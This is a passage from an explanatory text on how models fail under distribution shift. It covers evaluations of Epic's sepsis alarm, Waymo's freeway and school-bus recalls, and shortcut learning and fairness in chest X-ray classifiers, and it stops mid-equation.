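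The thresholds in the table show why these hospitals could not simply copy one another's settings. At a shared threshold of 29, Oregon would catch 60% of its cases. Emory and MetroHealth would catch more than 60%, but with more false alerts than they need to reach 60%. Michigan would catch fewer. If each additional point on the threshold loses the same proportion of the remaining cases, Michigan would catch 0.6^(29/14), or about 35%. It had 1,345 sepsis cases in the four months of the study, so the shared threshold would have missed roughly 340 more of them than Michigan's own threshold. The true figure depends on how Michigan's scores are distributed, but the shared threshold would miss more cases whatever the distribution.

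Wong and colleagues suggest two main reasons for the differences. Version 2 seems better at detecting sepsis that began before patients reached the hospital, which made up more of the cases at Emory and MetroHealth. The Michigan and Oregon sites were specialist centres with more complex patients and longer stays.

The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. In the first hour, version 2 gives no reliable score until a complete blood count is available, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. They made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. If they count as missed, Michigan's sensitivity falls from 60% to about 42%.

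### Does version 2 tell doctors anything new?

Version 2 still uses medication as an input, but it depends less on doctors having already acted. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues found no drop in AUROC when they stopped counting at the first antibiotic or blood culture order, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they stopped at the first lactate order. Version 2 clearly improves on version 1, though leakage may remain in some settings.

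A typical test makes the alarm look more accurate than it is on the ward, because it keeps only each patient's highest score, while staff have to respond to alerts as they come. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared the two approaches on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston, using version 2 without local tuning. With one score per patient, AUROC was 0.86 and precision was 14.5%. When they checked each hour whether a high recent score was followed by sepsis within eight hours, AUROC fell to 0.62 and precision to 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

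Wong and colleagues also examined individual scores and found higher AUROCs, between 0.75 and 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours. Local tuning may explain some of the difference. The method probably does too, because Tuttle and colleagues compared patients at the same hour of their stay. Most sepsis and most high scores begin early in the stay, and this shared timing raises the AUROC when a test pools all hours.

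Hospitals often mute an alarm for some hours after it sounds. Wong and colleagues recommend this to reduce workload, but acknowledge that it does not make alerts more accurate. In Tuttle and colleagues' simulation, muting for eight hours lowered AUROC to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later, correct ones. A hospital should therefore test the alarm with its muting rule switched on.

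There is little evidence that the alarm saves lives. Dutta and colleagues found only one study of Epic's model that suggested better outcomes, with 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced the alerts. But the study compared patients treated before and after the alerts began, and it identified sepsis from billing codes. If the alerts led staff to record more mild cases, the death rate would have fallen even if no patient had received better care.

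### The fairness audit

Wong and colleagues compared sepsis rates, typical scores and AUROC by age, sex, race and ethnicity. AUROC closely followed the sepsis rate across groups, with no large exceptions. This is reassuring about how well the model ranks patients within each group, but AUROC doesn't measure who gets an alert at the hospital's threshold.

Tuttle and colleagues reported those figures for version 2 at a threshold of 25, Epic's suggestion for a first evaluation.

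| Group | Sepsis rate | AUROC | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 0.87 | 35% | 1% | 23% |
| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 0.86 | 59% | 9% | 16% |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 0.75 | 67% | 32% | 14% |
| Asian | 2.9% | 0.85 | 59% | 12% | 13% |
| Black | 1.9% | 0.89 | 60% | 6% | 16% |
| White | 3.9% | 0.84 | 63% | 15% | 14% |

Sensitivity was similar across racial groups but differed by age. The alarm's AUROC was highest for the youngest of the three age groups, but it missed almost two thirds of their sepsis cases. That group had only 54 sepsis cases, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 48%, which is still well below the sensitivity for patients over 69.

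A low score is not necessarily unfair to a young patient whose risk really is low. But the hospital would accept about six false alerts for every true one among its oldest patients and only about three among its youngest. It could lower the threshold for younger patients and catch more of their cases, with alerts still as precise as those for older patients. An audit based only on AUROC would not reveal this option.

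Neither study could detect bias in the label. Sepsis-3 counts only patients for whom someone ordered both a culture and antibiotics. If doctors overlook sepsis more often in one group, the audit counts the model as correct when it also misses those patients. Missing diagnoses cause the same problem for health risk scores.

### Three definitions, three results

Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in the northeastern United States, without showing staff its scores. They checked the scores from 198,494 encounters against each of three common definitions of sepsis.

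| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | 2,366 | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Sepsis-3 | Research, and training version 2 | 5,832 | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 0.11 |

Average precision here is the area under the curve of precision against sensitivity. The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, but its alerts were most often correct under Sepsis-3, partly because more than twice as many cases meet that definition. A supplier could truthfully advertise an AUROC of 0.94 to a hospital whose own definition of sepsis would give 0.85.

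The definitions differ because they serve different purposes. The Adult Sepsis Event requires sustained antibiotic treatment as well as organ damage, which excludes many patients whose suspected infection turned out to be something else. SEP-1 relies on older criteria for inflammation, such as an abnormal temperature or pulse. A hospital should choose the definition that matches the patients it wants staff to treat earlier, and use it both to set the alarm's threshold and to check the alarm later. Changing the definition between those two steps could make a working model appear to fail or hide a real failure.

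### Retraining, recalibration and monitoring

Local retraining is the most thorough remedy hospitals have tried, since it can change how the model weighs every input. Mass General Brigham trained version 2 on about 250,000 of its own encounters from early 2023 and got an AUROC of 0.89 the following year, slightly above the 0.84 to 0.88 that Epic reported for its development sites. AUROC usually falls when a model moves to a new hospital. But no published study has compared locally retrained and unretrained versions on the same patients, so it is unclear how much of version 2's improvement comes from retraining and how much from its new label and algorithm. Retraining also needs many labelled patients, which a small hospital may not have.

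Recalibration is cheaper. It leaves the model alone and adjusts only the conversion of its score into a risk. A common method, Platt scaling, fits two numbers, a and c, in

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a·z + c))),

where z is the model's raw score. If only the base rate has changed, a stays at 1 and c is the logarithm of the new odds of illness divided by the old odds. In the pneumonia example from the first section, the base rate fell from 20% to 2%, so c is ln(0.0204/0.25), or about −2.5. A patient whose predicted risk was 50% then gets a corrected risk of 7.5%, which is the true figure. But as long as a is positive, recalibration keeps every patient in the same order, so it cannot raise AUROC. It would have done little for version 1 at Michigan, which ranked patients poorly.

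Monitoring shows when either remedy is needed, if a hospital tracks more than AUROC. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues trained separate models for two German hospitals on older records and tested them on later years up to 2021. For sepsis, AUROC did not differ significantly between years. Calibration shifted, but too little to affect the models' usefulness for decisions, and neither hospital saw a surge of alerts during the pandemic. Building the models for each hospital and excluding inputs that reveal a doctor's suspicion may have helped. The labels were diagnosis codes from discharge, so the researchers could not tell whether an alert came before or after the illness began.

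### Training methods meant to generalise

Training a model once in a way that withstands later changes would be more convenient. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, tested several methods for doing this on intensive-care records from a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. Four hours after a patient entered intensive care, the models predicted sepsis within the next week, as well as three other outcomes. Sepsis predictions worsened most over time. The AUROC of a sepsis model trained on 2008–2010 data was up to 0.09 lower in later years.

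Some of the methods find patterns that hold in every period. Others, called distribution matching, transform the inputs so that they have a similar distribution across years. These methods can use data from new patients whose outcomes are not yet known. The table shows the results some of the models would give for 100 patients admitted in 2017–2019, 11 of whom develop sepsis, if staff acted on any predicted risk above 10%.

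| Training data | Method | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | Ordinary training | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | Ordinary training | 3 | 29 |
| 2008–2016, plus 1,500 unlabelled patients from 2017–2019 | Distribution matching | 3 | 28 |
| 2017–2019 | Ordinary training | 4 | 23 |

Newer data helped much more than the special methods. A few of the methods did slightly better than ordinary training on the same years, and others did slightly worse. Training on data from 2017–2019 generally worked best, but a hospital cannot train a model on data it has not yet collected.

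Distribution matching can fail when the proportion of patients with sepsis changes. If 20% of patients had sepsis in the old data and 5% have it now, making the two groups look alike means making some new patients without sepsis resemble old patients with it. The method can also match the inputs perfectly even though their relationship to sepsis has changed. Guo and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to make a model robust without knowing what kind of shift to expect. Their results come from one hospital and methods available by 2022, so they do not rule out better methods, but for now regular updates with recent data are the safer choice.

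### Why concept shift is hard to see without fresh labels

A hospital can see each day's test results, model scores and number of alerts that same day. These are enough to detect a change in the mix of inputs, but detecting a change in how the inputs relate to sepsis requires knowing which patients had it.

Suppose an alarm catches 80% of true cases and has a false positive rate of 10%. One month, the share of patients with an alert doubles from 11.4% to 24%. Two very different explanations fit:

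| | Sepsis has become common | Another illness now looks like sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 2% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 22.9% |
| Share of patients with an alert | 24% | 24% |
| Precision | 67% | 7% |

If sepsis has become common, the alarm is working and the hospital needs more staff, but if another illness now resembles sepsis, nearly all the alerts are wrong. Lipton and colleagues' method, which calculates the base rate of sepsis from the share of alerts, would give 20% in both situations because it assumes that patients with sepsis look the same as they did before, and that patients without it do too. The alert counts from early 2020 are therefore ambiguous.

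Labelling new alerts can show whether precision has fallen, but a hospital needs many of them. To have a good chance of noticing a fall from 20% to 15%, it would need to review about 470 alerts. For the same chance in a group that receives 5% of the alerts, it would have to wait for about 9,400 alerts overall to collect enough from that group. The number of labelled cases needed rises steeply when performance is close to the required minimum. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculate that certifying an error rate of at most 10% in each of fifty groups takes 450 labelled cases per group if the true rate is 5%, but 13,407 if it is 9%.

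Reviewing alerts also doesn't show which sepsis cases the model missed. Finding those requires reviewing patients who scored below the alert threshold, and only about 1% to 3% of those patients had sepsis in Wong and colleagues' study. At that rate, reviewing 1,000 of their records would identify about 10 to 30 cases.

The alarm can also distort its own labels. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which are part of the Sepsis-3 definition, so a doubtful alert can help produce the label that makes it look correct. A correct alert can look false if prompt treatment prevents organ damage. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed about the same after version 2 arrived, which suggests that the alerts did not greatly change the labels. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals relied on the alarm for patient care. A practical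 alternative is to have doctors who cannot see the scores review a random sample of records every few months, including those of patients who never triggered an alert.

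## Driverless cars and rare road conditions

A hospital that reviews a random sample of records will find faults that affect many patients, but sampling seldom catches a failure that happens once in a million miles of driving. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. But in November 2026, California banned its cars from freeways because they kept driving into lanes closed for construction.

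### From sensors to steering

A driverless car repeats the same steps many times a second:

1. Neural networks turn data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects, such as a lorry or a row of cones, with a probability for each. This is perception.
2. Other models predict where each road user will go in the next few seconds.
3. A planner compares possible paths and picks the one with the lowest expected cost. The costs represent things like the danger of a collision, a broken traffic rule or a blocked road.

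Uncertain perception can lead to a bad plan. Suppose, using invented figures, that the planner assigns a penalty of 8 to staying behind a lorry that is braking hard and 10 to entering a closed lane. If perception gives a 60% probability that the cones ahead close the next lane, moving there has an expected penalty of 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the car drives between the cones. At 90%, the expected penalty is 9, so the car stays behind the lorry.

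### Closed freeway lanes

On two days in April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, attributes the failures to software that did not recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

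Waymo took its cars off freeways and updated the software in all 3,871 affected cars by 29 June. The new version recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. In the example above, these changes would raise both the 60% and the cost of 10.

The update did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites the company's later recall documents, which list eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or injury. That week, a Waymo car also tried to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

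California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then paused freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the other cities where it offered them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

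On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls. A recall of driverless taxis usually means new software or new limits on where they drive, since the company owns the cars. The first recall concerns closed freeway lanes and apparently covers the whole fleet of 4,488 cars. As of 30 November, the only remedy was to keep them off freeways. The second concerns intersections where police direct traffic. It followed a collision involving a car that had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished the software update for this second recall on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

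### School buses and floodwater

Behaviour that suits ordinary driving can be dangerous near a stopped school bus, just as it can in closed lanes. Getting out of a bus's way is normally good driving, and Waymo had designed its cars to do so. But when an American school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, other drivers generally have to stay where they are while children cross.

In August 2025, a software release changed how the cars predicted other vehicles' movements. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, wrongly calculated that they were blocking the bus, and moved off while the stop arm was still out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 cars and records 12 traffic citations and no collisions. In one incident that NHTSA investigated, a car drove around the front of a bus and down its other side, close to children getting off.

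Waymo changed its software between 5 and 17 November 2025 so that avoiding an obstruction no longer took priority over waiting for a school bus. A year later, the regulator opened a review of whether the change had worked, because most of the incidents it was examining had happened after the change (Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026)).

On 20 April 2026, floodwater exposed a planning fault in an empty Waymo car. On a road with a 40 mph limit, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, and it slowed down but kept going. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo used weather controls and map changes that same day to keep its cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May.

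### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo has published a comparison covering 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Its cars were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets.

Waymo's figure counts every crash with a reported injury, whoever was at fault. The figure for human drivers starts from police-reported crashes and miles driven by passenger vehicles in the same cities. Waymo weights this figure towards the areas where its cars drive most, and adjusts it for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), an earlier journal article covering 56.7 million miles, also matched vehicle type, road type and location.

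The city affects the comparison more than the adjustment for unreported crashes does. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer injury crashes.

| | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
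| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |

Waymo's crash rate varies much less between cities than the human rate, so the overall reduction depends heavily on where the cars drive. Waymo acknowledges that the share of unreported crashes may also differ between places. Driverless taxis sometimes travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure, but crashes that injured pedestrians were also 93% rarer than the human estimate. These results are strong evidence that the cars are safer than the average human driver on ordinary city streets. Waymo did the analysis itself, but the underlying crash reports are public, so other researchers can check it.

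The human figures exclude freeways, however, so the 82% cannot show whether the cars are safer than people there.

### How a rare condition disappears in an average

Waymo reports that its fleet had driven 220.6 million miles by the end of March 2026. The fleet was covering about 3.9 million miles a week that spring. At that rate, it would encounter a road condition that arises once in a million miles about four times a week. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would encounter it about once in 83 years.

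Over 271.3 million miles, the fleet would have encountered this condition about 271 times. That may be too few to learn from, because lane closures differ in layout, lighting, weather and traffic. Suppose there are a hundred equally common versions. The fleet would have encountered each one 2.7 times on average, and the chance of never having encountered a particular one is e^(−2.7), or about 7%. About seven of the hundred versions would therefore be missing from the data.

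Collecting more driving data adds examples of the rare condition, but it adds ordinary miles a million times as fast. The rare condition therefore stays the same small share of the data and, like a small group of people in a dataset, has little effect on training. Developers can give rare scenes more weight, but only once they know which scenes to look for.

Rare failures also barely change the safety record. Suppose the cars handled a condition they meet once in a million miles so badly that one encounter in twenty injured somebody. That would add 0.05 crashes per million miles, raising Waymo's rate from 0.67 to 0.72 and lowering the reduction compared with human drivers from 82% to 81%. Yet if each encounter lasted a mile, those miles would be about 75,000 times as dangerous as Waymo's average mile.

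The real incidents of October and November had even less effect on the average. If the fleet was still driving 3.9 million miles a week, the eleven incidents amount to about one in every two million miles. Since nobody was hurt, they add nothing to the count of injury crashes. An average over all road users also hides the fact that road workers face most of the danger from cars in closed lanes, just as an overall error rate can hide a model's errors on a minority.

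Because the cars share software, one fault can also make several cars fail at once. The seven cars in the Bay Area all entered closed lanes on the same day.

### When stopping is dangerous

When a driverless car meets an unfamiliar situation on a quiet street, stopping is often the safest choice, and Waymo's cars have to be able to do this without a human driver. Stopping would also have been right at the flooded road. But a car that stops in a moving freeway lane may be hit from behind, and one that stops in a closed lane may obstruct the workers or their vehicles. The car has to recognise the situation before it can choose a safe place to stop, and failure to recognise it is often the original problem.

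Rear-end collisions show the smallest improvement of any crash type in Waymo's comparison of its injury crashes with those of human drivers. Waymo cars were in 88 such collisions, 48% fewer than the 169 estimated for human drivers. These made up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. The published totals do not show how often the Waymo car was in front, or whether it had stopped unnecessarily. The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, so it would miss a collision between two other cars trying to avoid a stationary Waymo.

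A stopped car can also block the road. When a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights in December 2025, some Waymo cars waited at dark intersections for remote staff to confirm that they could proceed, and traffic built up around them. Under California's newer rules, stopping is not enough in some emergencies. Officials can close an area to driverless cars, and any already inside must leave (Sierra Daily News). A company has two minutes to direct its fleet out of or away from the area, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

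### Remote help, limits and updates

Remote staff can supply judgement that the software lacks, but they also make mistakes. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether the bus had its signals on. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, according to a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The software correction of November 2025 could not have prevented this failure, because the remote worker made the mistake.

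Remote help also becomes scarce when many cars need it at once. If 3,000 cars each ask one question an hour and an answer takes 30 seconds, 25 people can answer them all. If a power cut makes each car ask a question every five minutes, the company needs 300 people.

Limits on where and when driverless cars may operate take effect sooner than new software and do not depend on the car recognising the danger. Engineers call the permitted conditions the operational design domain, and the California DMV requires a manufacturer to specify it when applying for a permit. Limits are most useful against dangers that someone can predict, such as heavy rain or planned roadworks, and much less useful when an officer steps into an intersection.

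After 19 incidents, the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving when children were travelling to and from school. In November 2025, a regulator asked the company whether it would comply (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The January incident happened at 7:55 on a Monday morning, so at least one car was still driving when children were being picked up for school.

A fleet-wide update can correct every car within days, as the school-bus update did, but it can spread a new fault just as quickly. The August 2025 release had introduced the school-bus problem across the fleet.

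Simulation lets engineers test an update before passengers depend on it. They can take a recorded lane closure and vary the cones, lighting and traffic thousands of times, which partly makes up for having few real examples. But the engineers have to think of the variations themselves, and simulated drivers and sensor readings may differ from real ones, so a car can pass in simulation and still fail on the road. Waymo reported that its school-bus correction had passed validation before release, yet incidents continued.

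California's ban will remain until Waymo demonstrates that it has corrected the problem. Ordinary driving would provide that evidence slowly. If a fleet drives n miles without an incident, its true rate is below 3/n per mile, with 95% confidence. To show that closed-lane incidents had fallen from one in 2 million miles to fewer than one in 20 million, Waymo would need to drive 60 million miles without one, on its usual mix of streets and freeways. At its pace in spring 2026, that would take about 15 weeks. KQED reports that the ban covers testing as well as passenger trips, so the evidence will have to come from simulation, closed tracks or freeways in other states.

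## Chest X-ray models: shortcuts, and fairness that fails at a new hospital

A model can classify chest X-rays correctly for the wrong reason, and testing it at the hospital that supplied its training data won't reveal the problem. The problem may appear only when another hospital uses the model, and it can affect fairness between groups of patients as well as accuracy.

Most of the models in this section use the same design of neural network, DenseNet-121, which works in two steps:

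1. Many layers of calculation turn the image into a list of about a thousand numbers, called features.
2. A final layer multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability of, say, pneumonia.

Training adjusts both steps until the probabilities match the labels, which usually come from software that searches radiologists' reports. Nothing in this process restricts the network to the lungs, so it can use anything else in the image that predicts the label as a shortcut.

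### A pneumonia model that could tell hospitals apart

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on 112,120 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) hospital near Washington, on 42,396 from Mount Sinai in New York, and on both sets combined. They kept 3,807 X-rays from Indiana for external validation. The table gives each network's AUROC on images not used to train it.

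| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on the pooled images but did much worse at each hospital separately. This happened because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. In the pooled data, 91% of the cases came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the non-cases came from NIH, so most of the pairs used to compute AUROC matched a Mount Sinai case with an NIH non-case. A rule that ignored the image and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient had an AUROC of 0.861.

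The network could use such a rule only if it could recognise the hospital. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. But covering the token would not have helped much, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

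They then varied the strength of the shortcut by changing how they divided the pneumonia cases between the hospitals. Each new training set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC, both hospitals pooled | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

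The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network looked in internal tests. The decline in Indiana is less certain because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia, and each of the network's scores there could be off by about 0.09.

Training and testing at a single hospital does not remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

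A shortcut can be useless even if it works at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a tube appears in many X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung. A network that detects tubes would do well in most tests but miss untreated patients in the emergency department.

### COVID-19 detectors that recognised the data source

Early in the pandemic, X-rays of patients with COVID-19 were scarce. Many developers took their positive cases from one collection and their negative cases from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated this situation. They combined 408 COVID-19 images, mostly cropped from scientific publications, with the NIH images, all taken before the pandemic. They also built a second dataset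 from hospitals in one region of Spain, where they expected fewer differences between positive and negative images.

DeGrave and colleagues report that networks trained on either dataset had an AUROC above 0.99 on held-back images from the same dataset. When each network was tested on the dataset it had not been trained on, the AUROCs were 0.76 and 0.70, so the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing. Simpler networks had the same problem. The drop also appeared when networks were tested only against cases in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so it is unlikely that a difference in labels explains it.

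To find the shortcuts, the researchers produced saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence a prediction. The maps often highlighted left-right markers, image edges and the diaphragm, as well as the lungs. A highlighted region may still be unimportant, so the researchers edited the images and measured the effect. For one X-ray of a patient without COVID-19, the network predicted about a one-in-a-million chance of the disease. When the researchers replaced the left-right marker with one from a COVID-19 patient's X-ray, the predicted chance rose to about 50%. Only 4 of 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size raised it more.

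External validation would not have caught every shortcut here either. The networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and they could still do so on the other dataset. If COVID-19 is more common among men in both datasets, a network that partly detects men instead of the disease will pass the external test.

These detectors are now of historical interest. The Allen School (2021), the researchers' computer science school, reported DeGrave's view that clinical use was "rare or nonexistent" because doctors diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests. A review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable imaging models, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcuts as a major reason. It adds that shortcuts are not limited to COVID-19 or to particular network designs, and that more data may not remove them.

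Better data can help prevent some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that each check a dataset for one kind of shortcut. If such a network can separate positive from negative images by their sharpness, for example, a diagnostic model could do the same. These networks found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

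### Which patients the models wrongly cleared

A patient's age, sex or race can also act as a shortcut. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied three American datasets with 707,626 images in total. They looked at the label "no finding", which means the X-ray shows none of the listed diseases. A false positive for this label is a sick patient whom the model classifies as healthy. If a hospital used the model to decide which X-rays doctors read first, that patient would wait longer.

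Of the three datasets, only the one from a Boston hospital includes race and insurance. Among sick patients in that dataset, the model wrongly cleared a larger share of those who were female, under 20, Black, Hispanic or insured through Medicaid, the public scheme for people on low incomes. The share was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. For example, it was higher for Hispanic women than for white women. In the NIH images, the share was instead highest among men and patients over 80, but the estimate for the oldest patients is based on very few images.

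The model was also less likely to report disease in healthy members of the Boston groups. This suggests a bias towards predicting "healthy" for these patients, since images that were harder to classify would have raised both kinds of error. Such a bias can arise from differences in disease rates, even without prejudice in the data. Far fewer patients under 20 were sick, and a model that can estimate age will give a young patient a lower probability of disease from the same faint shadow. If the same threshold applies to everyone, the model then misses a larger share of sick young patients, as the sepsis alarm did.

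For the same reason, part of the pattern reverses under another measure, the share of sick patients among those the model called healthy. This share was lower for women than for men, and lower for the young than for the old.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also warn that nobody had checked whether the software that extracts the labels works equally well for every group. Like the records behind the health risk score, the labels may repeat doctors' missed diagnoses.

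### Why a model that encodes race may not use it

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that neural networks can predict a patient's self-reported race from medical images. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023) calls the accuracy astonishing, and radiologists cannot come close to it. Deleting race from a patient's record is therefore not enough to keep a model from using it here either.

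Nobody fully understands what the X-ray networks detect. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) studied networks trained on heart ultrasound videos. They predicted age and sex well at more than one institution, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer well. The networks seemed to infer race from other characteristics that differed between racial groups in the data. That finding may not apply to X-rays, but it shows that race can be predictable without any anatomical difference between races.

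A disease model can also contain information about race without using it. Suppose a network has two features, z₁ for a shadow on the lung and z₂ for something that differs between racial groups, and calculates the disease score as

score = 4·z₁ + 0·z₂.

Anyone with access to the features can predict race from z₂, but z₂ has a weight of 0, so it doesn't affect the diagnosis. If the weight were −1, patients with a high z₂ would need a darker shadow to get the same score, and the model would miss disease in them more often. Race would be just as easy to predict from the features in both cases. To find out whether a model uses race, researchers have to either look at its errors or change the features and see whether the diagnosis changes.

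### Measuring encoding and fairness in 3,456 models

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined how encoding, fairness and a change of hospital are related in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 models on X-rays from the Boston hospital, varying the training method and its settings. The models predicted an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung or no finding. The researchers then tested them on five other datasets, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam.

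To measure encoding, the researchers froze each trained model's features, fitted a simple regression to predict the patient's group from them, and used the regression's AUROC as the amount of encoding. To measure fairness, they compared how often the model missed disease in four pairs of groups: patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100, Black and white patients, women and men, and Black women and white men.

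All the standard models encoded these attributes, and the gaps in missed disease between age groups reached 30 percentage points. Models that encoded an attribute more strongly also tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for "no finding" and age, and 0.71 for fluid around the lungs and race. These correlations are consistent with the models using the attributes as shortcuts, but they don't prove it, because the encoding and the gaps could both depend on something else, such as how closely a model fitted its training images.

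A more direct test is to interfere with the encoding or the gap during training. Yang and colleagues tried several methods, including these:

- Resampling shows the network more images from groups with few examples, much like the reweighting that Amsterdam tried with its welfare fraud model.
- Group distributionally robust optimisation, or GroupDRO, trains for whichever group currently has the highest average loss.
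- Adversarial training adds a second network that tries to predict the patient's group from the features. The main network learns to detect disease while making the second one fail.

At the Boston hospital, ordinary models for detecting an enlarged heart had a 20-point gap between the youngest and oldest patients. GroupDRO and adversarial training could close the gap there while keeping a similar AUROC, and resampling helped in some cases.

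The corrections also made the models worse in ways that AUROC does not measure. For "no finding", models with smaller gaps in missed disease had larger gaps in calibration, with a correlation of −0.85 for age. A doctor could no longer interpret the same predicted probability the same way for young and old patients. Some trade-off between the two gaps is unavoidable because disease rates differ between young and old patients. Fairer models also had lower average precision.

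### Why the fairest model in Boston was often not the fairest elsewhere

A model's overall accuracy in Boston reliably predicted its accuracy in the other datasets, but its fairness in Boston did not reliably predict its fairness in them. Yang and colleagues measured the correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere for 16 combinations of disease and patient attribute. Five correlations were negative, meaning that models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and another three were positive but weak. The correlations ranged from 0.98, for fluid around the lungs and age, to −0.50, for a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race.

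A simple identity shows how this can happen. If G is the gap between two groups' error rates and Δ is the change in a group's error rate at the new hospital, then

G(new hospital) = G(old hospital) + Δ(group 1) − Δ(group 2).

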